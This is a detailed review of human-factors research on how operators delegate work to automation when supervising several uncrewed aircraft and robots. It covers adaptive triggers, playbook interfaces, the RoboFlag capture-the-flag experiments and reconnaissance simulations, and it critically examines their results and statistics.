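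Correct advice made people's decisions more accurate. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of advice, but not with the plain list. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent, because people had more reason to rely on it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that automation can do much of the work of gathering and analyzing information, but that people should keep a larger part in risky decisions unless the automation is extremely reliable. A playbook's "recommend" setting therefore gives the operator the final choice without ensuring that the operator thinks about it.

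### The argument for adaptable automation

The next issue is who changes these settings during a mission. Under adaptable automation, the operator changes the automation's share of the work. Under adaptive automation, the automation changes its own share, for instance when it detects that the operator is overloaded. Miller and Parasuraman made the case for adaptable automation in their 2007 paper on delegation. The argument has roughly five premises:

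1. The best division of work changes during a mission, so a fixed division will sometimes be wrong.
2. With automation of a given competence, operators can reduce their workload only by accepting less predictable results.
3. Automation that changes its own share of the work is harder to predict, and operators may not accept it.
4. Operators who make the changes themselves use automation more accurately and stay more aware of the situation.
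5. Delegating can be quick enough that making these choices does not use up the effort saved.

If all five hold, the operator should control the division of work through an interface that makes delegation easy.

Good evidence shows that a fixed division of work can be wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues with military air traffic controllers, who used software that advised them on descent paths. Pupil size and heart rate measurements indicated lower workload when the advice appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. Automation can also be "clumsy", adding work at the worst moment. When air traffic control changes the runway, for example, a crew may have to reprogram the flight management system during the last minutes of descent. These cases support both adaptable and adaptive automation, since they show that the amount of help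 should vary but not whether the operator or the system should decide when.

The trade-off between workload and predictability follows partly from logic. Suppose an operator orders an overflight when three aircraft and four routes are available. If the planner chooses both, there are 12 possible plans. Naming the aircraft reduces these to four, and choosing the route as well leaves one. Each choice adds to the operator's work and removes some uncertainty about what will happen.

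The number of possible plans overstates the operator's uncertainty, though. If the planner always takes the nearest aircraft and the shortest route, an operator who knows this can often predict the plan without specifying anything. The trade-off therefore assumes a fixed design, operator and level of competence. Training, a clear display or a well-defined play can make automation more predictable without returning any work to the operator, and much of a playbook's appeal depends on this.

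Handing over more control does not always reduce the operator's work, either, and can add to it. In an early experiment in Ruff and Calhoun's series, people took longer to complete a routing task when the level of automation was high, because they spent time checking the work of an imperfect aid.

Adaptive automation also creates uncertainty about who is doing the job. An operator may know how target recognition software works and still not know whether it is on. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite a 1994 warning by Billings and Woods that users may find such systems unpredictable. They add that several simulation studies had found evidence to the contrary, but that it was unclear whether their findings would hold in practice. They also expect that operators who take pride in their manual skills may not want a computer to decide when they can use those skills.

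Unpredictability may matter less if the adaptation is good. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied both qualities in ordinary software interfaces that adapted to their users. Greater predictability and accuracy each made people much more satisfied. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive part more. A wrong guess in such an interface usually does much less harm than a drone in the wrong place, so the result is only weak evidence about vehicle control, but it suggests that designers should weigh unpredictability against how often the adaptation is right.

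### When the operator is too busy to choose

A weakness of the adaptable approach is that operators are most likely to need help when several things go wrong at once, which is also when they have the least time to arrange it. They must decide what to hand over, find the right control and check that automation has taken over. Overload can also keep operators from realizing that they need help, because someone who misses a change on the map doesn't know they missed it.

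Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, measured how often operators miss changes on a map. Sixteen people supervised one simulated aircraft and one ground vehicle without automated help, while also answering radio messages and watching for icons that moved on the map. They noticed 35 percent of the moves made while they were working with the aircraft, and 13 percent of those that coincided with a flashing request for help from the ground vehicle. These operators could not have used their own count of missed changes to decide when to delegate, because they did not know about the changes they had missed.

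Too little work also causes problems. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* aims to keep the operator's workload within a suitable range, so the automation should also scale itself back when there is little to do. A bored, inattentive operator may be no more likely than an overloaded one to adjust the automation.

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify adaptive systems by what they change and by what triggers the change. Researchers have proposed several triggers:

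- Critical events, such as an incoming attack. Designers can match these to military tactics, but they have to anticipate the events, and the trigger ignores how well the operator is coping.
- The operator's performance. This responds to the individual, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that it can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to measure.
- Physiological signs of workload, such as heart rate. These can respond faster, but in 2007 no one had reliably shown that the sensors were suitable for rugged field use.
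- A model that predicts when operators will struggle. This assumes that all operators resemble the model.

Designers can also combine triggers.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger in their main experiment, with 16 new participants. Each five-minute mission had four jobs. Participants had six seconds to identify each of 20 targets seen by the aircraft. They handled seven stops by the ground vehicle, deciding at obstacles whether it should continue or take another route. They acknowledged their own call sign in a stream of 20 radio calls and answered occasional questions about the situation. Icons also moved on the map eight times per mission, and participants pressed the space bar whenever they noticed a move.

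The automation was an aid that recognized the aircraft's targets. In the manual condition, participants never had it. In the static condition, it came on halfway through each mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on halfway through only if the participant had noticed less than half of the four map changes so far. Each participant completed every condition twice with an easier radio task and twice with a harder one.

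| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge own call sign, second half | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Self-rated workload, 0–100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both forms of automation were clearly better than none on the map changes, the questions and workload. Adaptive automation was also significantly better than static on every measure in the table except the questions. The gain in noticing map changes was 14.9 percentage points, or about 35 percent. (The paper's results section gives 54 percent, which doesn't match its own figures.)

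The difference between static and adaptive automation is hard to explain, however, because participants received almost the same help in both. With the harder radio task, everyone in the adaptive condition fell below the threshold and got the aid at the same moment as in the static condition. With the easier task, the aid stayed off for three people the first time and one the second, so it came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions overall. Withholding it in four missions can hardly explain a gain of this size, and excluding the participants who hadn't received it did not change the statistical results. The advantage also did not depend significantly on the difficulty of the radio task. Chance, or some difference in how people approached the two conditions, may be responsible. The experiment provides strong evidence that the recognition aid helped, but much weaker evidence for triggering it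 by performance.

The trigger was also crude because it relied on only four map changes. If each change is noticed or missed independently, a person who notices half of them on average will notice fewer than two in 31 percent of missions by chance. Someone who notices only a quarter on average will still notice two or more about 26 percent of the time, and get no help. Measuring for longer would reduce both errors but delay the help.

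Parasuraman and colleagues argue that adaptive aid "levels" performance. In the first set of easier missions, the 13 people who received the aid caught up with the three who had done well enough not to need it. But three people are a very small comparison group. People selected for a high score on four events will also tend to score closer to their usual average on the next four, which could narrow the gap even if the aid had no effect.

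In Ruff and Calhoun's account of the Air Force experiments, automation took on more of an image analysis task when performance slipped across five types of task, and less when it recovered. People performed better with this adaptive automation than with a constant level, preferred it, and felt that it reduced their workload. This is evidence against the premise that operators will reject automation that adjusts itself.

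It also exposed a problem with using performance as the trigger. High automation improved performance on the measured tasks, which made the condition for reducing automation hard to meet. People therefore tended to stay at high levels, where complacency is more likely. The researchers then made it easier for automation to step down than to step up. This kept people more involved, and they still analyzed images faster and more accurately than with constant automation.

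Performance might have improved simply because the changes kept people alert. To check this, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, compared changes triggered by performance with changes triggered by the clock. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups, which had 24 people in total, although the performance-based group had significantly more changes. With so few people, the test could have missed a real difference, and the unequal number of changes makes the result hard to interpret. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up in which each person in the timed group would get the same schedule of changes as a partner in the other group. Until such a study shows an advantage over timed changes, the case for measuring performance during a mission is mostly theoretical.

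### Operator control against automatic control

Unlike these experiments, one described by Ruff and Calhoun let participants change the automation themselves. In some trials, the automation's share of the image analysis task changed automatically according to performance. In others, the same participants could change that share at any time by making selections in a window.

Under operator control, participants did slightly better at a separate task of detecting changes, which suggests that making the choices may have helped keep them alert. But they took slightly longer on average to analyze the images, as expected if managing the automation adds work. The experiment therefore gives some support to the premise that choosing improves awareness, but also some reason to doubt that delegation is always worth the added work. It is weaker evidence about plays, because participants adjusted the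 automation of one task and did not direct vehicles by calling named tasks.

The choices also varied with personality. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which automation went ahead unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose a level that required their consent. This is a reason for caution about the premise that operators will use automation more accurately if they control it. If personality determines the setting, operators may choose what feels comfortable even when the mission calls for something else.

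*Teaming with Technology*, a recent review, finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. The risks arise mainly when performance triggers changes in automation and users can't see why, or when the changes come at a bad time. The review also describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress used more active strategies and were more confident with adaptable modes than with purely adaptive ones. Performance-triggered changes sometimes made people feel more burdened, tired and anxious than changes they made themselves or changes triggered by events. One plausible reason is that help triggered by poor performance feels like a reprimand. These findings weaken the case for adaptive automation because it should be strongest under stress, though greater confidence and more active strategies don't necessarily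 mean better results.

Letting people choose a setting does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied how much information people should see about what automation is doing. People used the automation more accurately when they saw more information, but letting them choose the amount was no better than fixing it. This is only indirect evidence, because participants controlled the information and not the automation's share of the work. If the same were true of the share of work, adaptable automation would have little advantage over a well-chosen fixed setting. The RoboFlag experiments, which let people choose commands for a team of robots, test this more directly.

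The effort of delegating depends heavily on the interface. In Ruff and Calhoun's FLEX-IT prototype, an operator could switch between flying an aircraft by hand and speaking the name of a play. Nineteen operators of uncrewed aircraft found the approach promising after seeing storyboards and a demonstration. One of the intermediate controls was the "noodle", a flexible line extending from the aircraft on the map, which the operator bent into the desired path with the stick and throttle. People could typically draw a path in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this would take up about 90 percent less of an operator's attention than flying the path. Although they calculated the flying time rather than measuring it, the example shows how an interface can make a detailed instruction quick to give.

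Designers can use different methods for different decisions. Changing the division of work is itself a task, so an operator can delegate it with any of Miller's authority settings. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest several such arrangements. Operators could specify before a mission when automation should step in, as in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system for US Army helicopter pilots. During the mission, automation could ask permission to take over a task, which amounts to approval authority, or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects, which amounts to override authority. It could act without permission for certain safety responses, where waiting would be dangerous.

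These arrangements answer part of the adaptive objection, because an operator who gave instructions in advance does not need spare time during the emergency. Automation that starts from those instructions is also easier to predict. But the operator has to foresee the emergency, just as a designer does when choosing critical events as triggers, and a request for permission interrupts someone who is already overloaded. Override authority seems better suited to a brief overload, provided the operator can reverse the change quickly and a missed message would not be disastrous.

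### Work that people and machines share

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They argue that supervisory control, adaptive automation and similar approaches focus on how independently a machine can work, when designers should start from how people and machines depend on each other.

They point out that "autonomy" can mean either that a machine can do a job without help or that it is free from outside direction. A robot that can do every part of a job but starts only on command is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second. Nearly any machine counts as autonomous if the task is small enough. For example, some of the driverless cars that failed DARPA's Urban Challenge, a driving competition, could follow a road without traffic. Miller's dimensions handle these points fairly well, because designers who use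 them must specify the task and separate it from permission.

Automating one part of a job changes the rest. Suppose software lists options when a person asks, then selects one when asked to. If designers let it select one without waiting for the second request, it becomes more autonomous, but the person can no longer steer the choice and may never see the alternatives. Johnson and colleagues argue that designers can't identify these losses from a system's level of autonomy.

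They also emphasize help that the task does not strictly require. Good teammates mention that they are running late or that it has started to rain. If one of two drones on separate overflights detects smoke on the other's route, the first drone can still photograph its own target, so it has no failure to report. A human pilot would probably mention the smoke anyway.

Delegation theorists can reply that delegation as Miller describes it already includes duties to communicate, since a subordinate must report when it can't comply, and that settings such as inform and monitor require further communication. They can also reply that either the human or the machine can be the supervisor, because Miller deliberately leaves this unspecified. The ground vehicle in the 2009 experiment did something close to delegating upward when it stopped at an obstacle and waited for a person to decide whether it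 could pass.

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, adds that automation cannot save people any mental effort if they must know everything it is doing and why. What a person has delegated should determine what the automation reports. On this view, designers could make the smoke report part of the play, for instance by requiring each drone to report hazards that affect any task under the same operator.

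This works for the kinds of dependence that designers foresee, and Johnson and colleagues offer a method for finding more. For each step of a job, the designer lists what the person does, what the machine does, and what each needs from the other. For example, a machine selecting an action may need to know the person's preferences, and the person may need to see how the machine ranks the options. A playbook designer could do the same for every subtask in a play and use the results to decide what the drones report and where the operator can step in. The method is therefore compatible with delegation, although Johnson and colleagues would regard the command relationship as only one part of the teamwork. Their article does not report an experiment showing that systems designed this way perform better.

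Levels of automation remain common in design despite these criticisms. *Designing by Degree* finds that many such frameworks fit poorly with the models of decision-making that people use to assign responsibility. It proposes a framework for developing "team design patterns", which are reusable solutions to recurring problems in human-automation teamwork. A play is also reusable, but it mainly describes how to do a task. A team pattern could add the responsibilities that the operator and the vehicles have to each other during the task, such as who must warn whom about the smoke.

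## Does freedom to choose the level of detail help? The RoboFlag experiments

Advocates of adaptable automation assume that operators gain more from choosing how much to delegate than they lose in time spent choosing. Researchers tested this with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person directs a team of robots. They varied which commands the player could use to compare plays, waypoints and mixtures of the two.

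### The game and its commands

A player's robots start in a home zone, where they are safe, and the team's flag stands in a separate defense zone. A robot can travel 30 meters before it has to refuel at home. A cone on the screen marks what each robot can see. The player selects a robot and presses a button to give it a command. Shankar, Jin and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing RoboFlag Users’ Situational Awareness*, describe these commands:

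| Command | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Circle offense, or decoy and attack | Tries to capture the opponent's flag |
| Patrol | Guards its own side of the center line |
| Guard position | Guards an area the player picks |
| Chaser | Looks for the nearest opponents and chases them |
| Go | Returns to the home zone |
| Stop | Stops |
| Destination | Travels to a point the player picks |

"Destination" is waypoint control, and the offensive and defensive commands are plays, though much simpler ones than "Airfield Denial". Each play triggers a behavior that programmers wrote in advance, and no planner breaks it into subtasks or checks whether it will work. RoboFlag therefore tests the freedom to choose between levels of command but hardly tests the planning part of a playbook.

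### Plays, waypoints or both

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which players directed up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents.

In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. The delegation interface raised the players' success rate and shortened their missions, probably because players could reassign their robots once they saw which kind of opponent they faced. An opponent that attacks leaves its own flag exposed, while patrolling robots are wasted against an opponent that stays at home.

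The result shows the value of responding to the opponent, but software may be able to do this too. The robot soccer software that chose its own plays also adjusted to opponents during a match. The experiment did not compare the players with automation of that kind.

It is also unclear whether delegating made players more aware of the game, as advocates of adaptable automation expect. Shankar and colleagues cite an early RoboFlag experiment by Parasuraman, Galster and Miller that varied the opponent's style and the uncertainty of the environment. Ratings of overall situation awareness did not differ significantly between conditions.

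The second experiment tested flexibility more directly. Players did better when they could use both plays and waypoints than when they had only one of the two, but they also rated their workload slightly higher.

Giving players both kinds of command could have hurt their performance, because real players take time to choose and sometimes choose badly. A perfect player who decided instantly would never do worse with both, since that player could still do everything that one kind allows. Parasuraman and colleagues' result means that, in this game, players found enough occasions to use each kind of command to make up for the time and errors that choosing added. The small rise in workload suggests that choosing also took some effort.

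### Four robots and eight

The third experiment varied the abstraction of a command and the number of robots that received it, which are two of Miller's dimensions of delegation. Furukawa, who took part in the research, describes the eight interfaces in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005).

| Interface | Commands available | Robots per command | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
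| Individual-waypoint | Waypoints | One | Restricted |
| Individual-play | Plays | One | Restricted |
| All-waypoint | Waypoints | All | Restricted |
| All-superplay | Superplays | All | Restricted |
| Select-waypoint | Waypoints | Player's choice | Flexible |
| Select-play | Plays | Player's choice | Flexible |
| Select-superplay | Superplays | Player's choice | Flexible |
| Select-select | All three | Player's choice | Flexible |

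The plays were "circle offense", "circle defense" and "patrol border". A superplay combined several plays and needed at least two robots. Players could choose an offensive, defensive or mixed superplay.

With four robots, players performed better with the flexible interfaces. With eight, the advantage disappeared.

Furukawa and the other researchers suspected that full flexibility had become too much work. The number of options makes this plausible. A player can form 15 different groups from four robots, including groups of one, and 255 from eight. With the three plays and three superplays in the select-select interface, that gives 78 possible orders for four robots and 1,506 for eight, not counting waypoints. No player considers them all, but someone who wants to send "a few" robots after the flag still has to decide which ones, and that decision gets harder as the team grows.

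The size of the opposing team could also explain the results, because the opponent always had as many robots as the player. A player with eight robots had eight opponents to watch, and might have had trouble keeping up even with a simple set of commands. Games with eight robots against four would help separate the effort of commanding a team from the effort of following the opponent.

It is also unclear whether the advantage disappeared or only shrank. Furukawa writes in one place that the benefit was eliminated and in another that it was "somewhat reduced". This matters to designers because a smaller benefit might still be worth having. Finding no significant difference between the interfaces does not show that they were equally good.

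Some of the restricted interfaces were also weak competitors. With all-waypoint, every command went to the whole team, so a player could not send half the robots to attack and keep the other half back. Few designers would propose such an interface for a real mission, so beating it is weak evidence that flexibility would beat a sensible fixed design, such as calling a play for one robot at a time.

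Players' workload ratings followed a different pattern from their performance. They rated their workload higher with eight robots than with four. They also rated it higher with the three interfaces that offered only waypoints than with four of the interfaces that offered plays or superplays. The waypoint-only interfaces included select-waypoint, which counted as flexible, so having plays available seems to have reduced workload whether or not the player could choose the group. This is the best evidence in the RoboFlag experiments that plays themselves help. The comparison does not cover select-select, where the burden of choosing should be greatest.

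Part of that burden may come from the design of the screen. In the version of RoboFlag that Shankar and colleagues examined, the play buttons were in no particular order, so a player in a hurry had to hunt for the right one. They built a new interface that grouped the buttons into offense, defense and general commands and hid the settings that players rarely change during a game. A second interface also used each robot's color to show its fuel and its shape to show the kind of play it was running.

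Twenty-four people tried all three versions and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Rating (mean) | Original | Grouped buttons | Grouped buttons and robot status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand on attention | 5.21 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| Attention available | 3.25 | 5.13 | 5.46 |
| Understanding | 2.67 | 5.46 | 5.58 |
| Overall situation awareness | 3.21 | 5.13 | 5.29 |

Both new versions scored significantly better than the original on every rating, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. Practice may explain some of the gain, because everyone trained on the original for ten minutes before using the new versions. The ratings measure how aware people felt, and Shankar and colleagues did not record game scores to show how well they played. Still, the gain was large enough to suggest that the limit at eight robots may not be a fixed property of human attention and that a better layout might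 raise it.

### Modeling the player's workload

To examine the workload explanation, Furukawa built a computer model of a RoboFlag player. The model divides the player's work into recognizing the situation, deciding what to do and giving the command. The time each task takes is drawn from a normal distribution with the negative values cut off. Each task also makes demands on some of five mental resources: visual, auditory, cognitive, motor and speech. The software adds up these demands over 60 simulated seconds. For each interface, Furukawa ran the model 1,000 times with four robots and 1,000 times with eight.

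Two assumptions drive the results. Deciding takes longer when the player has more options. The player also sometimes has to step in and correct the robots, with a probability that depends on the type of command and the size of the team. For interfaces with selectable groups, Furukawa used these probabilities:

| Commands | 4 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Plays | 0.10 | 0.20 |
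| Superplays | 0.05 | 0.10 |

For commands that went to the whole team, the probabilities were a quarter lower. (The published figure of 0.75 for superplays with eight robots appears to be a misprint for 0.075.)

Simulated workload was higher with eight robots and generally higher with waypoints alone. It was also high with select-select, particularly with eight robots. Furukawa reports that these results closely matched the players' ratings, except that simulated workload was much lower than the players' ratings for the two interfaces that commanded the whole team at once. Furukawa then reran the simulation for those two with the higher probabilities from the table above, and the match improved.

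The agreement is weak evidence because the assumptions largely determine the result. Furukawa doubled the chance of intervention for eight robots, so workload had to rise. Assuming that players with more options take longer to decide was bound to put the fully flexible interface at a disadvantage. Changing the probabilities after seeing a mismatch makes the later agreement even weaker evidence. The model shows that the workload explanation is coherent and that fairly ordinary assumptions can produce the pattern, but it can't show that the explanation is right.

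The model also produced workload figures but no wins or mission times, so it can't show how much extra workload would cancel the benefit of flexibility. Team size had only a small effect on workload. Furukawa reports a highly significant difference between four and eight robots (F = 60.3), but with 16,000 runs even a slight difference will be significant. The F value implies that team size accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in workload between runs.

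### The time it takes to change strategy

A player who changes strategy, for instance from attack to defense, also loses time in doing so.

Psychologists who study task switching usually separate the time a switch takes from its switch cost, the extra time compared with repeating the same kind of command. Suppose, for illustration, that a player gives six commands:

| Time | Kind of command | Seconds since last command | Repeat or switch |
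|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Defense | – | – |
| 2.0 s | Defense | 2.0 | Repeat |
| 7.0 s | Offense | 5.0 | Switch |
| 10.0 s | Offense | 3.0 | Repeat |
| 16.0 s | Defense | 6.0 | Switch |
| 18.5 s | Defense | 2.5 | Repeat |

The repeats take 2.5 seconds on average and the switches 5.5, so the switch cost is 3 seconds.

A later RoboFlag experiment compared switching between tasks under high and low levels of automation, with teams of four and eight robots. Players were faster when they repeated a task than when they chose to switch, and switching took longer under high automation. This may be because players who have left the robots alone must first work out what the robots are doing.

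These results call for some caution because the players chose when to switch. People tend to change strategy when something has gone wrong, and any command might take longer at those moments. A long gap may also mean that the robots were doing well and the player saw no reason to interfere. This could make high levels of automation look slower than they are, since robots at those levels are supposed to run for a while without help.

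Slow switching between strategies is a serious drawback in a fast contest against an opponent but a minor one in most surveys or searches, because its effect depends on the length of the mission. Suppose that each change of strategy takes 4 seconds longer with plays than with waypoints, and that calling plays saves 10 seconds of routine commands in a one-minute game. Two changes would use up 8 of those 10 seconds, and a third would make plays slower overall than waypoints. In a two-hour search with one change of plan, the extra 4 seconds would hardly matter.

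In the experiment, team size had no effect on how much time players lost each time they switched strategy, so slower switching can't explain why flexibility stopped helping at eight robots. Players with eight robots may have had to switch more often, which would have increased the total time lost. Or they may have lost time choosing groups of robots rather than changing strategy.

### Overriding brittle plays

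Together, the experiments suggest that flexibility helped because the plays were brittle, meaning that they worked in the conditions their programmers had expected and worked badly outside them. Suppose a robot is carrying out "circle offense" when two defenders get in each other's way and leave a gap in front of the flag. The play has no instruction for this, so the robot carries on as before, but a player who can set waypoints can send it straight through the gap.

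In another RoboFlag experiment, 12 paid participants played with either more or fewer robots than a simulated opponent, using a flexible or a restricted interface. Both the number of robots and the type of interface affected how well the player and the team did. The results fitted earlier findings that brittle automation acted at the wrong time. Earlier work with the game had also found that players with small teams struggled more against an equal opponent when they had only automation to command. This is probably because a player with few robots has none to spare if one attacks too early.

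The RoboFlag results therefore support flexibility more than they support plays. In the second experiment, players did best when they had both plays and waypoints, so the results don't support giving operators plays while taking away detailed control. Adding plays did help, because players with both kinds of command also did better than players with only waypoints, and workload ratings in the third experiment were lower with plays. Lower workload might help even more when operators have other duties, but the game couldn't test this because it gave players nothing else to do.

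Better plays might have reduced the need for flexibility. Players with only a few fixed behaviors to use against an active opponent will almost certainly want to override something. If a planner could have adjusted the timing of each attack, waypoints might have added much less. But flexibility could matter more in real missions, since weather, terrain and faulty sensors cause more kinds of surprise than a flat playing field does. Later experiments in aircraft simulations tested plays that fit the situation poorly.

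The participants and setting further limit the conclusions. The samples were small and consisted of students, who had no training in directing vehicles and no professional habits to unlearn. Players in a fast-paced game have little chance to get bored or lose track of a team that has been running on its own. Losing a game also has few consequences, so players had less reason than someone supervising real aircraft to check what the robots were about to do.

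Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a company that proposed to build on the delegation approach, described the benefit of adaptive over static automation as "well documented" and cited the 2005 RoboFlag paper. This overstates the evidence. The players in those experiments chose the commands, so the automation was adaptable, not adaptive. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, also published in 2007, Parasuraman and two Army researchers called the evidence preliminary and wrote that much more work was needed to learn whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. The eight-robot result supports their caution, because the benefit disappeared when the game became more demanding.

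Operators seem to want flexibility anyway. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, participants in a study by Calhoun and colleagues could switch between four control modes, but they asked to be able to use several within a single task. RoboFlag players did something similar when they called a play for most of the team and steered one robot by waypoints, which helped them most when the team was small.

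## Plays compared with manual control in reconnaissance tasks

RoboFlag players only had to direct robots, but a reconnaissance operator has to send aircraft to the right places and also watch what their cameras show. Plays that take over the steering could get cameras into position sooner and leave the operator more time to look at the images. Experiments have had mixed results on whether plays also make the job feel less demanding.

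### From six steps to two

Fern and Shively (2009) compared three ways for one operator to control several simulated aircraft: manual control, automation of one aircraft at a time, and plays that directed several aircraft together. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) cites this experiment and later work by Shaw and colleagues (2010) as evidence that plays improve performance and reduce workload.

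In their slides *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, Shively and Sadler (2020) summarize a simulation with three matching modes. They don't name the experiment, but it appears to be the one from 2009. Their example is an attack that needs two aircraft, one to point a laser at the target and another to fire a missile.

| Mode | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Manual control | Arm the laser, point it at the target, send the coordinates to the armed aircraft, switch to that aircraft, arm the missile, fire |
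| Automation of one aircraft | Select the "Lase" script, switch aircraft, arm the weapons, fire |
| Plays | Select the "Prosecute Target" play, fire |

The script saves steps on the first aircraft, but the operator still has to switch to the second and prepare its weapons. The play coordinates both aircraft for the operator, but a human still decides whether to fire.

With plays, operators found and attacked targets faster, did better on a secondary task, and rated their workload lower. The slides give no sample size or significance tests, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. The plays also fitted the mission exactly. Fewer button presses usually take less time, so a macro that stored the same steps might have produced much of the gain. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for packaging routine steps together than for the planning software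 behind a full playbook.

Shively and Sadler also describe demonstrations with real vehicles. At Fort Ord, California, in April 2009, plays directed a small helicopter, a ground rover and two simulated aircraft, and the air and ground vehicles coordinated to deliver a load slung under the helicopter. A 2011 demonstration at Fort Hunter Liggett used two real aircraft and two simulated ones. It was meant to test plays for scouting a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire. In their example of a play for troops under fire, one aircraft watches over the troops and looks for a way out, a second shows the operator the wider situation, and a third drops medical supplies.

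The slides list reduced workload as a feature of the 2009 demonstration but describe no comparison with manual control. The demonstration shows that plays can run on real vehicles, which the simulations could not show, but it can't show how much effort plays save.

### Two operators sharing three or five aircraft

Fern and colleagues, who worked for NASA, the US Air Force and Israeli institutions, recruited six pairs of male friends or co-workers for their 2018 study. All the participants played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had served in the military or flown an aircraft of any kind.

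Each pair shared three or five simulated aircraft for eight minutes at a time. One partner watched a building entrance downtown, and the other a suburban road. Both could see every camera feed, but only one could control a given aircraft at a time. A partner who needed another aircraft had to request it, and its current controller had to agree.

The participants had four jobs, in order of priority:

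1. Attack high-value targets, which were military vehicles that had suddenly acquired a gun. This required finding the vehicle with a second aircraft's camera, preparing a laser and a missile, and firing.
2. Track other military vehicles until they stopped or acquired a gun.
3. Mark civilian vehicles as friendly by centering a camera on them and pressing a button.
4. Answer chat messages about the mission, such as how many targets they had tracked.

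Under manual control, participants set waypoints for each aircraft and aimed each camera by hand. The second mode added three sensor tools. One showed where every camera was pointing and which aircraft would have a clear view of a chosen spot. Another adjusted the zoom to keep the same patch of ground in view, and the third linked cameras so they all pointed at the same place.

The third mode provided three plays. "Surveillance" sent aircraft to circle chosen points and aimed their cameras there. "Route Recon" flew aircraft along a road and swept the cameras along it. "Prosecute Target" locked the cameras on a vehicle and readied the laser and missile, but the participant still had to engage the laser and fire. Participants could choose the aircraft for a play or let the software choose from those they controlled.

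Each participant completed four missions in each mode, covering both locations and both numbers of aircraft.

| Measure | Manual | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets attacked correctly | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Time to attack, downtown | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
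| Composite score | 0.616 | 0.475 | 0.662 |

Participants marked significantly more civilian vehicles with plays than in either of the other modes. Downtown, they took about half as long to attack targets with plays as with manual control, but on the road the modes did not differ significantly in speed. Accuracy in tracking military vehicles averaged 59 percent and did not differ between modes.

The faster attacks downtown probably came from getting a second camera onto the target, which was difficult among tall buildings and other traffic. The sensor tools produced the same gain, so participants did not need to delegate the whole task to get it. But they attacked far fewer targets correctly with the tools than with either plays or manual control. Fern and colleagues suggest that people need time to learn when a general-purpose tool will help, whereas they can see what a play is for from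 a name such as "Route Recon". Participants had only two practice missions in each mode, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

Rated workload did not differ significantly between the three modes, between three and five aircraft, or between the two locations. It averaged about half of the scale throughout.

Having five aircraft raised the composite score from 0.552 to 0.617. The effect of the control mode on this score did not depend significantly on the number of aircraft. If plays are valuable mainly because they keep the operator's effort from growing with the number of aircraft, their advantage should have been larger with five. However, two people shared the five aircraft, so each directed only two or three, which may be too few for this difference to appear.

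### Why the summary and the scores disagree

Fern and colleagues write in their summary that Playbook gave "better performance overall" than both manual control and the sensor tools. Plays had the highest composite score, but the difference from manual control (0.662 against 0.616) was not statistically significant, even on a fairly lenient test that does not correct for the number of comparisons. Plays and manual control both scored significantly higher than the sensor tools.

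The summary ranks the averages, while the significance test assesses whether a gap this large could easily have arisen by chance. Fern and colleagues also combine the advantages of plays over different alternatives. Attacks were more accurate with plays than with the sensor tools, and attacks downtown were faster with plays than with manual control. Plays had a significant advantage over both alternatives on only one measure of accuracy, the marking of civilian vehicles.

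The scoring system helps explain why the better marking did not significantly improve the composite score. Participants earned 50 points for attacking a high-value target, 20 for tracking a military vehicle, 5 for marking a civilian one and 10 for answering a message correctly. They lost 100 points for attacking the wrong vehicle and smaller amounts for missing the other events. A mission with three high-value targets, seven other military vehicles, 30 civilian vehicles and six messages would have a maximum score of 500.

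In such a mission, a participant using plays would mark about 2.4 more civilian vehicles than one using manual control. Each additional vehicle marked earns 5 points and avoids a 2-point penalty, so the gain is about 17 points, or 3.3 percent of the maximum. One more successful attack adds 10 percent, and one attack on the wrong vehicle subtracts 20 percent. Each mission has so few high-value targets that luck with a single one could outweigh the whole benefit of better marking.

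Fern and colleagues point out that the composite score ignores speed and argue that including it would favor plays. This is reasonable, since half a minute matters when an armed vehicle is driving through a city. But the size of the advantage would depend on how much weight speed received, and in a fair test the researchers would set that weight before seeing the results.

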